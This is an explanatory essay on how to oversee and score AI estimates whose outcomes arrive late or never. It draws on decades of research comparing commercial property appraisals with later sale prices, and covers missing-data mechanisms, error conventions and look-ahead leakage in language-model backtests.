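# Overseeing AI judgments when ground truth arrives late, rarely or never

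## What it means to score an estimate when few outcomes are known

Scoring an estimate means comparing it with what later happened. Weather services can do this every day because they record each day's rain. Many of the judgments that organizations now take from AI systems are harder to score. In seconds, a model can value a building, estimate the probability of an event ten years away or rate a loan applicant, but the outcome that would show whether it was right may come years later, in only a handful of cases, or never. The system's overseer, meaning whoever is accountable for it (a bank's risk team, a regulator, the developer), therefore has to judge many estimates from few results.

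Property investors faced this problem long before AI. Appraisers value thousands of commercial buildings every quarter, but only a few of those buildings sell, so most appraisals can't be checked against a sale price. Economists have studied the appraisals of buildings that did sell since the 1980s, and some of what they learned may apply to AI.

### The terms, and 1,000 buildings

An *estimate* is a person's or an AI's judgment with a checkable target, such as a value, a probability or a risk score. The *outcome* is the later observation the overseer checks it against, such as a sale price, a default or the yes-or-no resolution of a forecast question. *Ground truth* is the quantity the estimator set out to estimate, and an outcome is only evidence of it. A sale price is evidence of a building's market value, but a seller in a hurry may take less than the building is worth.

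Usage of "ground truth" varies. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI-generated data in economics, Dell and Rambachan (2026) use it for the labels that a careful measurement process produces, and warn that it does not mean fundamental truth. The warning matters when the labels come from experts who disagree. In *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue from probability theory that when expert answers vary widely, a real expert may score little better than someone who labels at random. Testing against such answers can therefore make a weak system look as good as a doctor.

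The *target population* is all the estimates the overseer wants to vouch for, with or without an outcome. *Selection* is the process that determines which of those estimates receive an outcome.

Suppose an AI values 1,000 buildings on 1 January, and 80 of them sell within a year. The target population is the 1,000 valuations. Selection is whatever led 80 owners to sell and 920 to keep their buildings. Suppose also that each valuation is a *frozen estimate*, meaning the operator recorded it before anyone involved could know the sale price, and nobody changed it afterwards.

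We can measure error on the 80 in two ways. *Signed error* is the outcome minus the estimate, as a share of the estimate. If the AI values two buildings at $10 million each and they sell for $11 million and $9 million, the signed errors are +10% and −10%. These cancel when averaged, so the average signed error measures bias, the AI's tendency to value buildings too high or too low. *Absolute error* ignores direction, so it averages 10% for the same two sales. This average measures how far off the AI typically is on a single building.

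Each of the other 920 buildings has a market value, but the overseer can't observe it without a sale. The average signed error over the whole stock is 0.08 times the average for the sold buildings plus 0.92 times the average for the unsold ones. If the average error is zero for the sold buildings, and the unsold ones would have fetched 10% less than the AI's figure, then the average for the whole stock is −9.2%, even though the sales record shows no bias. How well the sales record measures bias across the whole stock depends on how closely the 80 sold buildings resemble the 920 unsold ones.

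### Late, rare, selected or never observed

"Delayed" or "missing" ground truth can refer to at least four different conditions, though people often speak of them as one. A remedy for one condition may not help with another.

Long-range forecasts are a clear example of *late* outcomes. An overseer who can wait long enough can score them against what happened. *ForecastBench* (2024) tests language models on the probabilities they give for future events, with resolution dates from 7 days to 10 years away. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), it releases 500 new questions every two weeks, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half from data series such as share prices. While a market question is open, ForecastBench scores the model against the previous day's crowd forecast. The crowd forecast is a *proxy*, an early measurement used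 in place of an outcome that is not yet known.

Outcomes are *rare* when few ever arrive, or when few of them carry much information. AI systems now write thousands of investment rationales, which are reasoned cases for a trade or a holding. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) points out that a sound investment thesis may look wrong for two quarters and prove correct over five years, while a short trade can profit by accident. A long-term thesis therefore yields only one informative but noisy result every few years. A tempting substitute for these results is an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. Chang and colleagues do not treat human experts as the answer either, because experts face the same delay.

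Clear outcomes can be rare even when enough time has passed to observe them. In *From Checker to Forecaster*, Manchuliantsau (2026) used start-ups from 2012 to 2014, whose fates were long settled, to test a system for ranking business strategies. Only 21 cases had a clear result, 6 good and 15 bad. The system's score, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.756, with a 95% interval from 0.471 to 0.980. Guessing would score 0.5, so the data are consistent with both a system no better than guessing and a nearly perfect one.

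Credit scoring has the third condition, *selected* outcomes, because a lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that accepted applicants are the ones who looked least risky, so a model's accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on everyone who applies. Waiting longer or adding more accepted loans does not help. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that when the German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, the default rate was 1.7 times the rate among normally accepted customers.

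Other judgments have outcomes that are *never observed*. An AI reviewer may call a scientific paper novel and significant, but no later event will show whether it was right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests only objective defects, such as wrong calculations and unsupported citations, and leaves out novelty and significance because they generally lack a clear ground truth. Comparison with human reviewers does not provide one either. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found limited overlap among human reviewers, and less at the journal *Nature Communications* than at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Strictly, a verdict of "novel" becomes an estimate only once somebody names a target for it, such as citations after five years, and citations are at best a proxy for novelty.

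The conditions can also occur together. In the running example, sale prices arrive up to a year late, there are only 80 of them, and owners choose which buildings to sell.

### Four claims an overseer may want to make

"The AI's valuations are good" can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

A good score may mean that this particular estimate is right. For example, the AI valued a warehouse at $10 million, and the warehouse is worth about that. If the warehouse has sold, the sale price provides one noisy check. If it hasn't, the overseer can only reason from the absolute errors on similar buildings, and the conclusion will be a range.

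A pension fund that owns all 1,000 buildings cares more whether *the estimates are unbiased on average*, since overvalued and undervalued buildings offset each other in the total. Cannon and Cole (2011), in *How Accurate Are Commercial Real Estate Appraisals?*, measured both kinds of error for human appraisers, who missed later sale prices by more than 12% on average, but by 4% to 5% when overestimates and underestimates were allowed to cancel. The closest equivalent to this lack of bias for probability forecasts is calibration. About 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 70% happen.

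A buyer choosing between two products needs to know that *estimator A beats estimator B*. This can be easier to show, because the two share some of the noise. The hurried seller's low price shifts A's and B's signed errors in the same direction, so much of its effect cancels in the comparison. But both estimators must be scored on the same cases. ForecastBench requires every model to answer every question and fills in a naive forecast where one is missing, so that no model gains by skipping the hard ones. Even if A beats B, A may not be good enough to use. Manchuliantsau similarly cautions that a system can rank cases correctly while its probabilities are wrong, and that neither correct ranking nor accurate probabilities show that acting on the ranking improves decisions. Halving well-calibrated probabilities, for instance, leaves the order unchanged but makes the probabilities too low.

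The most ambitious claim is that *the estimator will stay reliable on new cases*. Past outcomes support this claim only on the assumption that the new cases resemble the old. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, draws on a distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of test items and accuracy over the wider population they come from. Even a perfect score on the fixed set can mislead if the wider population changes. The change may not be obvious. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, describe models whose performance declines as their input data shift, while processor and memory readings stay normal. If interest rates jump next January, last year's 80 sales are a weak guide to next year's valuations, and 800 sales from the same year would have the same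 weakness.

### Three ways for outcomes to go missing

Whether the known outcomes represent the missing ones depends on why the missing ones are missing. Statisticians sort the reasons into three kinds, a scheme that *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) traces to Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Kozodoi and colleagues write out the scheme for lending, where *X* is everything on record about an applicant, *y* is whether the applicant would default, and *a* is whether the lender observes *y*.

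Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when P(*a* | *X*, *y*) = P(*a*), meaning that neither the record nor the outcome affects whether the outcome is visible. For example, if a lender approved applicants by lottery, its borrowers would be a fair sample of its applicants, and their default rate would estimate the rate for all applicants. Lenders do not normally work this way, but an overseer can create the same condition with a *random audit*, drawing cases by lot and paying to learn their outcomes. Dell and Rambachan show that a random sample of checked cases lets an analyst correct an average for the AI's errors even when the AI is badly biased. A poor AI still leaves a wider margin of error, because its mistakes vary more from case to case. Random audits are limited for buildings, because nobody can order an owner to sell and a second appraisal would only give another estimate.

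Outcomes are *missing at random* when P(*a* | *X*, *y*) = P(*a* | *X*), meaning that, given what is on record about a case (*X*), whether its outcome is seen (*a*) does not depend on what the outcome is (*y*). Despite the name, the selection need not be random. A lender that always follows its scorecard and keeps every input to it meets the condition, because two applicants with identical records get the same decision, so acceptance adds no information about who will repay. An analyst can then give more weight to the accepted applicants who most resemble the refused ones, provided some accepted applicants do resemble them. If the scorecard turns away everyone below a cutoff, the lender has no repayment data there, and, as Kozodoi and colleagues note, reweighting the accepted cases cannot supply it.

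*Missing not at random* covers the rest, where P(*a* | *X*, *y*) ≠ P(*a* | *X*). Whether the outcome is seen depends on the outcome itself, even after the analyst has accounted for everything on record. *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification* (2025) gives the example of patients who withhold symptom reports during severe episodes, so the worst values are the most likely to be missing. In lending, this can happen when an employee overrides a scorecard's recommendation to approve a loan after learning of a court judgment against the applicant, which the scorecard has no field for. The refused applicant is then a worse risk than an approved applicant with an identical record.

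The data rarely show which of the last two situations holds, because nobody recorded the facts that would tell them apart. The overseer has to argue for one or the other from knowledge of how the selection worked, and should expect others to dispute the conclusion.

### What appraisal offers, and where the comparison may fail

Most financial assets trade often enough for their prices to measure performance, but buildings sell rarely and no two are alike. In *Valuation and Sale Price Comparison Analysis 2025*, written for the index provider MSCI, Kakka and Vargas (2026) explain that this is why the industry checks valuations against sale prices. Between sales, investors depend on appraisals and on a *price index*, which tracks the value of a whole stock of assets using either appraisals or the prices of the few that sell.

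In the United States, the National Council of Real Estate Investment Fiduciaries (NCREIF), a body of institutional investors and managers, runs the best-known index of this kind. The index covered 13,160 properties worth $943 billion as of NCREIF's July 2026 release, *Institutional Real Estate Returns Rise for a Fourth Straight Quarter* (2026). According to its method note, NCREIF's *NPI Snapshot Report 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), appraisals set each property's market value, the index takes a return for each property every quarter, and a property leaves the index in the quarter it sells. Cannon and Cole found that, in full years from 1984, the share of index properties sold ranged from 3.5% (in 1984 and 1985) to 17.2% (in 1998). In the first half of 2010, 2.0% sold. The running example's 80 sales in 1,000, or 8%, fall within the full-year range.

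This is close to the position of an AI's overseer, and it has a long record. Cannon and Cole studied 7,214 sales across two booms and two slumps. Errors in the appraisals can also lose investors money, because investors move in and out of some property funds at appraised values, and an informed investor can profit from a wrong one at the others' expense. Although the properties are described as "valued every quarter", about half of those sold had no fresh appraisal two quarters before the sale; their managers had carried an older figure forward. The sold properties are also not a random sample, as the heading "Losers are being sold" in NCREIF's *Second Quarter 2026 Data and Indices Results Webinar* (2026) suggests.

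Applying findings about appraisers to AI systems is still an argument by analogy. Cannon and Cole studied valuations that fund managers reported between 1984 and 2010, none of them made by an AI. The analogy looks weakest in three places.

One difference is that errors are less independent when a single model values all 1,000 buildings than when many firms and people produce the appraisals in an index. If the model mishandles vacant floors, it will repeat the mistake in every building that has them. Adding a second model is at best a partial remedy. Dell and Rambachan cite evidence that leading models, which share designs and much of their training data, tend to err on the same items, and that more capable models err more alike. Human appraisers are not independent either. Cannon and Cole found their errors highly correlated across properties at the same date, since appraisals lag the market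 together. The difference is therefore one of degree, but checking one model against 80 sales can still provide far fewer than 80 separate pieces of evidence.

Models also change faster than appraisal practice. Dell and Rambachan observe that developers frequently retire proprietary models. By the time the eightieth building sells, the operator may have replaced the model that valued it. The sales then show how accurate the old model was, and trusting its successor means assuming that the two make similar errors. Costa treats a test result as the joint product of the model, its instructions, its computing budget and the scoring procedure, so a new prompt can be enough to make past results inapplicable, even if the model stays the same.

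Few appraised buildings sell, but any of them could, and the price could then be compared with the appraisal. Much of what people now ask AI to judge, such as the merit of a research paper, has no equivalent of a sale price. For these judgments, the record of building appraisals offers a way to think about error but no outcomes to measure it with.

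## Comparing appraisals with later sale prices

A building's appraisal and its later sale price are from different dates, and the owner may have refurbished the building in between. Researchers therefore adjust the two figures before comparing them. The adjustments are simple, but they can change the result by as much as the error being measured.

### From a sale price to an error

An appraiser values an office building at $10.0 million. The owner then spends $0.2 million on improvements and, six months after the appraisal, sells the building for $11.0 million. Prices of similar buildings rise 3% in the meantime. The raw gap between price and appraisal is 10%, but part of it has nothing to do with the appraiser, who valued the building as it stood, at that day's prices. Cannon and Cole remove that part as follows:

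1. Choose the appraisal to test. They take the value on record two quarters before the sale, because managers often replace the last one with the price they have already agreed.
2. Add the cost of later improvements to the appraisal: $10.0 million + $0.2 million = $10.2 million.
3. Roll the sale price back to the appraisal date by dividing it by one plus the market's growth: $11.0 million ÷ 1.03 = $10.68 million.
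4. Compute the signed error: (10.68 − 10.2) ÷ 10.2 = +4.7%. The absolute error is the same figure without its sign.

They estimate the market's growth by averaging each quarter's change in value across index properties of the same type. They count the quarter of the sale only up to the sale date. If values rise 2% in each of two quarters and the building sells halfway through the second, the divisor is 1.02 × 1.01, or about 1.03.

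The adjustment can also make an error larger. Suppose a second building, also valued at $10.0 million, has no improvements and sells for $9.8 million in the same market. The raw gap is −2%, but the rolled-back price is $9.51 million and the error is −4.9%.

Kakka and Vargas, whose annual comparison for MSCI covers 26 countries, adjust the appraisal forward instead of adjusting the price back. For the first building this gives $10.0 million × 1.03 + $0.2 million = $10.5 million, and an error of 4.8%. However, they stop the market adjustment three months before the sale because they assume the buyer and seller agreed on the price then. If half of the 3% rise came in those last three months, the error becomes 6.3%. They also exclude some sales, including portfolio sales and any building whose price differs from its adjusted valuation by 50% or more. The 50% rule removes data errors but also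 the largest appraisal errors, so it lowers the average absolute error.

Both methods are weakest in their figure for market growth, because it comes largely from appraisals of other buildings. If those appraisals lag behind prices, the adjustment is too small. If the market in the example had risen 6% while the appraisals showed 3%, the first building's error would be 1.7%, not 4.7%. In a slump, the adjustment can be too large. For appraisals made in 2009, Cannon and Cole's average signed error is −8.9% before the market adjustment and −3.5% after it. Appraised values fell by 8.7% in the first quarter of that year and 6.9% in the second, probably in part because appraisers were catching up with price falls from 2008. Rolling sale prices back by those amounts treats the catching-up as a new fall in the market, which makes the earlier appraisals look more accurate than they were.

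The same $11.0 million sale has now produced errors of 10%, 6.3%, 4.8%, 4.7% and 1.7%, depending on the convention used. Anyone scoring an AI's valuations faces the same choices and should settle them before the first sale comes in, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the convention that makes the model look good.

### Twenty-five years of American sales

Cannon and Cole began with 9,439 properties sold between 1982 and mid-2010. After they removed partial sales, hotels and buildings with too few appraisals, 7,214 remained: 2,473 industrial properties, 2,085 offices, 1,436 apartment properties and 1,220 retail properties. After all adjustments, half of the appraisals came within 8.1% of the rolled-back price. The mean absolute error was higher, at 12.5%, because a minority of the appraisals had very large errors.

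Sale prices were above appraisals on average, and the gap was wider for expensive buildings. The average signed error was +3.9% when every building counted equally and +5.5% when buildings were weighted by value. Weighting can matter a great deal in small groups. For 30 retail properties appraised in 1995, the average signed error was +17.1% with equal weights and −1.1% with value weights, probably because a few small properties had very large errors.

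The figures vary widely from year to year, which the totals don't show. In the table, a positive signed error means buildings sold for more than their appraisals. All figures include the market adjustment. The last column covers only external appraisals (those by outside firms) and gives more weight to valuable buildings, while the other columns count each building equally.

| Year of appraisal | Sales | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error, external appraisals |
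|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 136 | −8.3% | 10.8% | −15.6% |
| 1997 | 403 | +8.3% | 13.4% | +2.0% |
| 1999 | 268 | +2.1% | 7.8% | −0.1% |
| 2001 | 310 | +1.7% | 8.5% | +2.9% |
| 2004 | 717 | +10.0% | 16.0% | +7.3% |
| 2005 | 697 | +10.6% | 16.1% | +7.1% |
| 2006 | 606 | +11.6% | 16.5% | +16.2% |
| 2007 | 397 | +2.8% | 11.3% | +3.4% |
| 2008 | 174 | −11.0% | 14.2% | −20.2% |
| 2009 | 305 | −3.5% | 13.4% | −3.8% |
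| All years, 1984–2009 | 7,214 | +3.9% | 12.5% | +2.3% |

Appraisals were too low in booms and too high in slumps, so an average over the whole cycle hides most of the error. Over the full period, buildings sold for an average of 2.3% more than their external appraisals. But buildings appraised in 2006 sold for 16.2% more, and buildings appraised in 2008 sold for 20.2% less. Pooling the 116 sales from 2006 with the 64 from 2008 gives an average of about +3%, which is far from the error in either year. A pension fund with $1 billion of externally appraised buildings in 2008 could have expected to sell them for about $800 million, if they resembled the ones that sold, even though appraisals had been too low two years before.

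Comparing signed with absolute error for the same period shows how much the errors run in the same direction. In 2008 the external appraisals had a mean absolute error of 20.6% and a signed error of −20.2%, so nearly all of the property, by value, was appraised too high. In 2009 the figures were 11.6% and −3.8%, which means there were substantial errors in both directions and many cancelled. An AI's overseer can make this comparison for every quarter and every model version without collecting more data. When the two figures are close, adding buildings to the portfolio will not make it safer, because few of the errors cancel.

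### Who made the appraisal, and what the market was doing

Cannon and Cole found that outside appraisers were no more accurate than a manager's own staff, contrary to their expectation. The mean absolute error was 11.7% for 1,583 external appraisals, 10.8% for 1,759 internal ones, and 13.5% for the 3,872 buildings where the manager had carried an older figure forward. A fresh appraisal made more difference to bias than to absolute error. The average signed error was +2.3% for external appraisals, +3.4% for internal ones, and +8.1% for carried-forward figures.

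These results led Cannon and Cole to question whether outside appraisals are worth paying for. Their comparison can't settle that, because managers did not order external appraisals at random and the types of appraisal are unevenly spread over the cycle. For example, 180 of the external appraisals but only 14 of the carried-forward figures come from 2009. Deliberate overvaluation is also hard to detect from sales data. According to MSCI's *The Risks of Appraisal Uncertainties in Private Real Estate* (2024), when US firms valued more of their own assets, they had an incentive to hide falling values and hope for a recovery before clients left. A manager who is propping up a building's value has little reason to sell it, so the error may never appear in the sales data.

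Much of the lag comes from the evidence appraisers use. They work from a building's income, the prices of comparable buildings and the cost of rebuilding. In the income method, value equals annual net income divided by a capitalization rate, the yearly return that buyers demand. A building earning $500,000 is worth $10 million at a rate of 5%. If buyers now demand 5.5%, it is worth $9.1 million, but an appraiser who takes the rate from last year's sales will still value it at $10 million. Other appraisers who rely on the same sales will make the same mistake. In *Beyond the Three Approaches*, Fisher (2026) sees notable limitations in all three methods, particularly when markets are volatile.

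An AI trained on completed sales would be learning from equally old evidence, which is a reason to expect a similar lag.

To see how far market conditions could explain the errors, Cannon and Cole averaged the signed errors in each of 106 quarters. They then regressed these averages on five measures: growth in property values, the number of index properties sold, and one-year changes in income returns, investors' required yields and construction costs. Together the five explained 50.7% of the variation in the quarterly averages. They conclude that appraisal error is "largely systematic" and that appraisers could reduce it by taking such factors into account.

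That percentage applies to quarterly averages. A similar regression on individual buildings, with details such as property type and ownership added, explained only 7.4% of the variation in signed error and 3.8% in absolute error. Averaging a quarter's sales removes most of the error peculiar to each building and leaves the shared error, which market conditions can explain. The quarterly result could help correct the total value of a fund, but it is of little use for correcting the appraisal of a single building.

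Another difficulty is that the five measures describe the quarter of the sale, two quarters after the appraisal, so an appraiser could not have known all of them. The regression therefore accounts for past errors better than it would have prevented them.

### More sales, but no better appraisals

Cannon and Cole found that appraisal errors were larger in quarters with more sales. Each additional 100 sales in a quarter went with an average absolute error about 2.2 percentage points higher, or 1.4 points once the regression included the other four measures. This surprised them, because more sales should give appraisers more comparable prices. Their explanation is that a high number of sales is a sign of a frothy market, in which buyers overpay.

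MSCI's *Lighter Transaction Evidence May Not Be the Constraint for Valuations* (2026) reports a weaker version of the same pattern for its global index from 2000 to 2025. The yearly absolute gap between valuations and prices had a correlation of 0.26 with the number of transactions and 0.46 with how fast values were rising or falling. MSCI infers that fast-moving markets, rather than a shortage of sales, cause the gap.

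There are too few data to separate the two causes so neatly. MSCI's transaction counts start in 2007, which leaves at most 19 yearly figures. Even if we treat each year as independent, a correlation of 0.26 over 19 years has a 95% interval of about −0.22 to 0.64, and a correlation of 0.46 over 26 years has one of about 0.09 to 0.72. The count also covers transactions worldwide, while someone appraising an office in Lyon needs local sales. Because booms bring both more sales and faster price changes, neither study shows that an extra comparable sale is useless to someone valuing a particular building. They do suggest that plenty of recent evidence doesn't guarantee accuracy while prices are moving.

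Kakka and Vargas also state that error grows with the time between valuation and sale, and Cannon and Cole's carried-forward figures fit that pattern. Comparisons between countries don't always fit it. In 2025 the average interval was 9.6 months in Germany and 5.1 months in Canada, yet the value-weighted absolute gap was 7.2% in Germany and 9.0% in Canada.

### Whether valuations are "dependable"

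In MSCI's 26 years of data, sale prices averaged 2.9% above valuations. The absolute gap averaged 9.3% and varied little from year to year. In the downturn years of 2008, 2009, 2023 and 2024, prices averaged 2.6% below valuations. MSCI concludes that valuations are "a dependable benchmark for pricing decisions even when markets move quickly". The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells indexes built on these valuations. However, it also publishes the yearly figures for each country, so others can check its conclusion.

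In the United States, sale prices were below valuations by 9.5% in 2008, 10.1% in 2009, 9.0% in 2023 and 5.3% in 2024. The global average gap in 2009 was only −2.4%, partly because errors elsewhere had the opposite sign, as in Sweden, where buildings sold for 10.7% more than their valuations. Averaging over countries hides errors in the same way as averaging over years. In 2025 the global signed gap was +0.1%, but national gaps ranged from −5.5% in Canada to +6.4% in Switzerland, and the average absolute gap was 7.6%.

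MSCI itself was more pessimistic in its 2024 post, written after some US funds had restricted withdrawals. It put the US signed gap at −6.8%, the largest of the 12 countries it compared. MSCI also reported that by mid-2024, appraised values of offices in central business districts had fallen 43% from their peak, while an index of transaction prices had fallen 51%. An office worth $100 million at the peak would then be appraised at $57 million but sell for $49 million, a signed error of −14%. MSCI acknowledged that the managers may own better offices than the market as a whole, but pointed out that their investors have no independent way to check.

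"Dependable" fairly describes appraisals on average, over many years and a worldwide portfolio. But a US fund that let investors leave at appraised values in 2009 or 2023 would probably have overpaid them.

MSCI's average absolute gap of 9.3% is smaller than Cannon and Cole's 12.5%, but this doesn't show that appraisals have improved, because MSCI covers more countries and later years, weights buildings by value and drops the largest misses. American data give little sign of improvement. Cannon and Cole cite an early study of 147 sales from 1978 to 1984 that found an average absolute error of almost 9%, which is lower than their own figure.

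### Correcting appraisals with machine learning

If appraisal errors follow a pattern, a model might learn to correct for it. In *Boosting the Accuracy of Commercial Real Estate Appraisals*, Deppner, von Ahlefeldt‑Dehn and colleagues (2023) tried this on 7,133 US properties sold between 1997 and early 2021. They used the same index as Cannon and Cole and again tested the appraisal from two quarters before the sale, but they gave the model information about market movements instead of rolling prices back. The appraisals had a mean absolute error of 11.12% and a mean signed error of +2.71%, and their accuracy had not clearly improved over the final decade.

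The model predicted each appraisal's error from 50 facts about the building, its location, its finances and the economy. The method, called boosting, starts with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts buildings into groups with similar errors. A second tree then predicts what the first got wrong, and the process repeats many times. To test the model, Deppner and colleagues divided the sales into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine. They then used the predicted errors to correct the appraisals.

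The correction reduced the mean absolute error by about one-sixth, from 11.12% to 9.25%. The error fell from 8.62% to 6.82% for apartments, from 12.50% to 10.02% for industrial properties, from 11.52% to 9.89% for retail and from 11.71% to 10.27% for offices. The signed error went from +2.71% to −0.81%, so a small bias remained in the other direction. Location was the most useful information, accounting for nearly 40% of the model's predictive power. Changes between the appraisal and the sale accounted for only about a quarter, which suggests that appraisers were missing things they could have known at the time, such as price differences between neighborhoods.

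The model made these gains with the benefit of hindsight. Its inputs include the year of the sale and market data up to the sale, neither of which an appraiser has. Deppner and colleagues also do not say whether the training sales all came before the test sales. If they split the sales without regard to date, a model predicting the error on a building sold in 2009 had already learned from other 2009 sales.

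The crash shows how much this could matter. For 2009 sales, the signed error shrank from −20.46% to −1.51%. An appraiser working in late 2008 could not have made that correction, because the model learned it from sales that had not happened yet. Deppner and colleagues describe the result as an after-the-fact understanding of the market and warn that such models can't predict a kind of downturn that is absent from their training data.

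A stricter test would train the model on sales up to the end of 2007, then apply it unchanged to the appraisals of 2008. The gain would probably be smaller, and the correction might even do harm in the first year of a crash, because a model trained on a boom would have learned to raise appraisals. Correcting an AI's valuations from its past errors carries the same risk, and a correction fitted to one AI may also fail on its replacement.

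### The sale price as a noisy reading

All of these figures use the sale price as the right answer. US banking regulations, which Deppner and colleagues quote, define market value as the "most probable price" in a competitive and open market, with both sides well informed and neither under undue pressure. A building could sell for many different prices, and the one it does sell for may not be the most probable. *Commercial Real Estate as an Asset Class* (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2019) describes a sale as a private deal between one buyer and one seller in an illiquid market. If the buyer owns the plot next door, the price may be well above what anyone else would pay.

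Such noise makes appraisals look worse than they are. Suppose appraisals scatter around true market value with a standard deviation of 10%, and prices scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 8%. The gap between appraisal and price then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 8²), or 12.8%. If the noise follows a bell curve, even a perfect appraiser would show an average absolute error of about 6.4%. An overseer can't determine from the sales record alone how much of a 12.5% average error comes from the appraisals and how much from the prices.

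Noise in sale prices affects the average signed error less, provided the noise is independent from one sale to the next. Over 100 sales, an 8% scatter in prices adds a standard error of only 0.8 percentage points to the average. Deppner and colleagues view bargaining as this kind of noise, which moves individual prices away from value unpredictably but not in any systematic direction.

That assumption is doubtful in a boom or a slump. If Cannon and Cole are right that buyers overpay in overheated markets, then part of the 16.2% gap in 2006 was the buyers' error rather than the appraisers'. Slumps put sellers under pressure. NEREJ's *Financial Digest*, a trade-press column, describes research on 2,076 properties that lenders had taken back and liquidated between 2007 and 2011, which found that appraisals had overvalued properties, often significantly. But a lender selling repossessed buildings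 in a crash does not fit the legal definition's unpressured seller, so the gap combines appraisal errors with forced-sale discounts, and more sales of the same kind would not separate the two.

Whether a difference between an appraisal and a later sale price counts as error depends on what the estimate is for. A bank that wants to know what it could recover from a defaulted borrower next month needs the forced-sale price, and even an accurate appraisal of market value will be too high for that. An overseer should write down which price an AI is supposed to estimate, and then decide which sales are a fair test of it.

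The best available estimates, the appraisals after machine-learning correction, had a mean absolute error of 6.8% for apartments, which puts a rough ceiling on the noise. As long as the noise is independent of the corrected appraisals, it can't average more than that among the apartments tested, because any remaining appraisal error would only widen the gap. It is harder to say how far below 6.8% the noise lies. Two sales of the same building a few months apart would help, since the building's value would have had little time to change, but Kakka and Vargas leave out properties bought and sold within the same year, which are the most likely to provide such pairs. Without an estimate of the noise, an overseer who requires an AI to come within 3% of apartment prices on average can't know whether any valuer could meet that standard.

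## Keeping the estimate and the outcome independent

An appraiser who already knows a building's sale price can match it exactly, so the match is not evidence of skill. The errors in the previous section measure the appraisers' skill only if the appraisers didn't know the prices, the appraisals didn't influence the prices, and the appraisers treated the buildings that sold the same way as the others. An AI's overseer needs the same conditions. The first is harder to ensure with a language model, because its training data may include the outcome.

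### Appraisals that already contain the price

Cannon and Cole found 7,399 sold properties with an appraisal on record before the sale. For 3,450 of them, or 47%, the last recorded value exactly equaled the net sale price because managers had entered the agreed price.

Testing those figures would have made the industry look far more accurate than it is. If the other 3,949 properties had an average absolute error of 12.5%, adding 3,450 properties with zero error would reduce the average to 6.7%. Testing the value from two quarters before the sale avoids this, but Cannon and Cole had to drop another 185 properties because they had only one appraisal before the sale.

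It is easy to find valuations that exactly match the sale price, but harder to find those that a leaked offer only partly influenced. If an appraiser hears of an $11.0 million offer and raises a valuation from $10.0 million to $10.7 million, the data don't show the offer's influence. MSCI's comparison excludes every valuation from the three months before a sale. Kakka and Vargas call those months the "influence window" and the valuation before them the last "uninfluenced" one. They acknowledge that the right length may vary between markets and countries. If a sale takes six months to negotiate, an "uninfluenced" valuation may still reflect an early offer. A longer window would exclude more of these valuations, but the remaining ones would be older and would need larger market adjustments.

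The same problem is more visible in mortgage appraisals. In the United States, the lender usually orders the appraisal after the buyer and seller have signed a contract, and the appraiser sees the agreed price. An appraisal below that price can endanger the loan, so appraisers are under pressure to confirm the price. Close agreement between these appraisals and sale prices is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. A fairer test would have a second appraiser value the same house without seeing the contract.

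### Backtests on events a model may remember

The AI counterpart is a *backtest*, in which the overseer asks a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. The overseer can score the answers immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes asking about unresolved questions and waiting for the answers as the gold standard, but that can take months or years. A backtest risks *look-ahead leakage*. For example, a model trained in 2026 and asked to "forecast" 2023 may reproduce the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it.

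The pilot of RouteCast, the start-up ranking system described earlier, is a small example. In July 2026 Manchuliantsau had a language model judge the 21 companies without their names, web addresses, investors or obvious brand cues, and compared its results with those of a judge that saw their identities. The comparison again used the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance of scoring a random success above a random failure. The 6 successes and 15 failures form 90 such pairs.

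The blinded judge scored 0.678, equivalent to 61 of the 90 pairs. The judge that saw identities scored 0.761, or about 68. We would expect a higher score if the model recognized some of the companies, but the 95% intervals (0.419 to 0.897 and 0.515 to 0.944) mostly overlap. Each success appears in 15 pairs, so recognizing a single company could account for the difference. Manchuliantsau does not claim that leakage caused it, and warns that distinctive facts may have let the model recognize some of the blinded companies too.

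Manchuliantsau also froze RouteCast's score files before adding the outcomes. Freezing them prevents a researcher from adjusting scores to fit the results, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. The companies' outcomes were public long before the pilot, so these were not frozen estimates in the strict sense.

Larger studies give stronger evidence that models remember outcomes. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated US facts, including monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For example, one question was about inflation in June 2023, with 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4% as the options. Their accuracy score excludes numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's figure. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 76% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with about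 27% expected by chance.

They then tested common safeguards. One is to ask the model which facts it knows and discard the questions about them. GPT-5 said it knew only 38% of the facts, yet it was right about 61% of the ones it said it did not know. That figure was 75% for facts from before its knowledge cutoff and 33% for later ones. The 33% roughly measures how often guessing and general reasoning succeed, so most of the accuracy above that level probably comes from memory.

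Another safeguard is to tell the model to answer as of a past date, but this can make remembered answers look like predictions. The instruction cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

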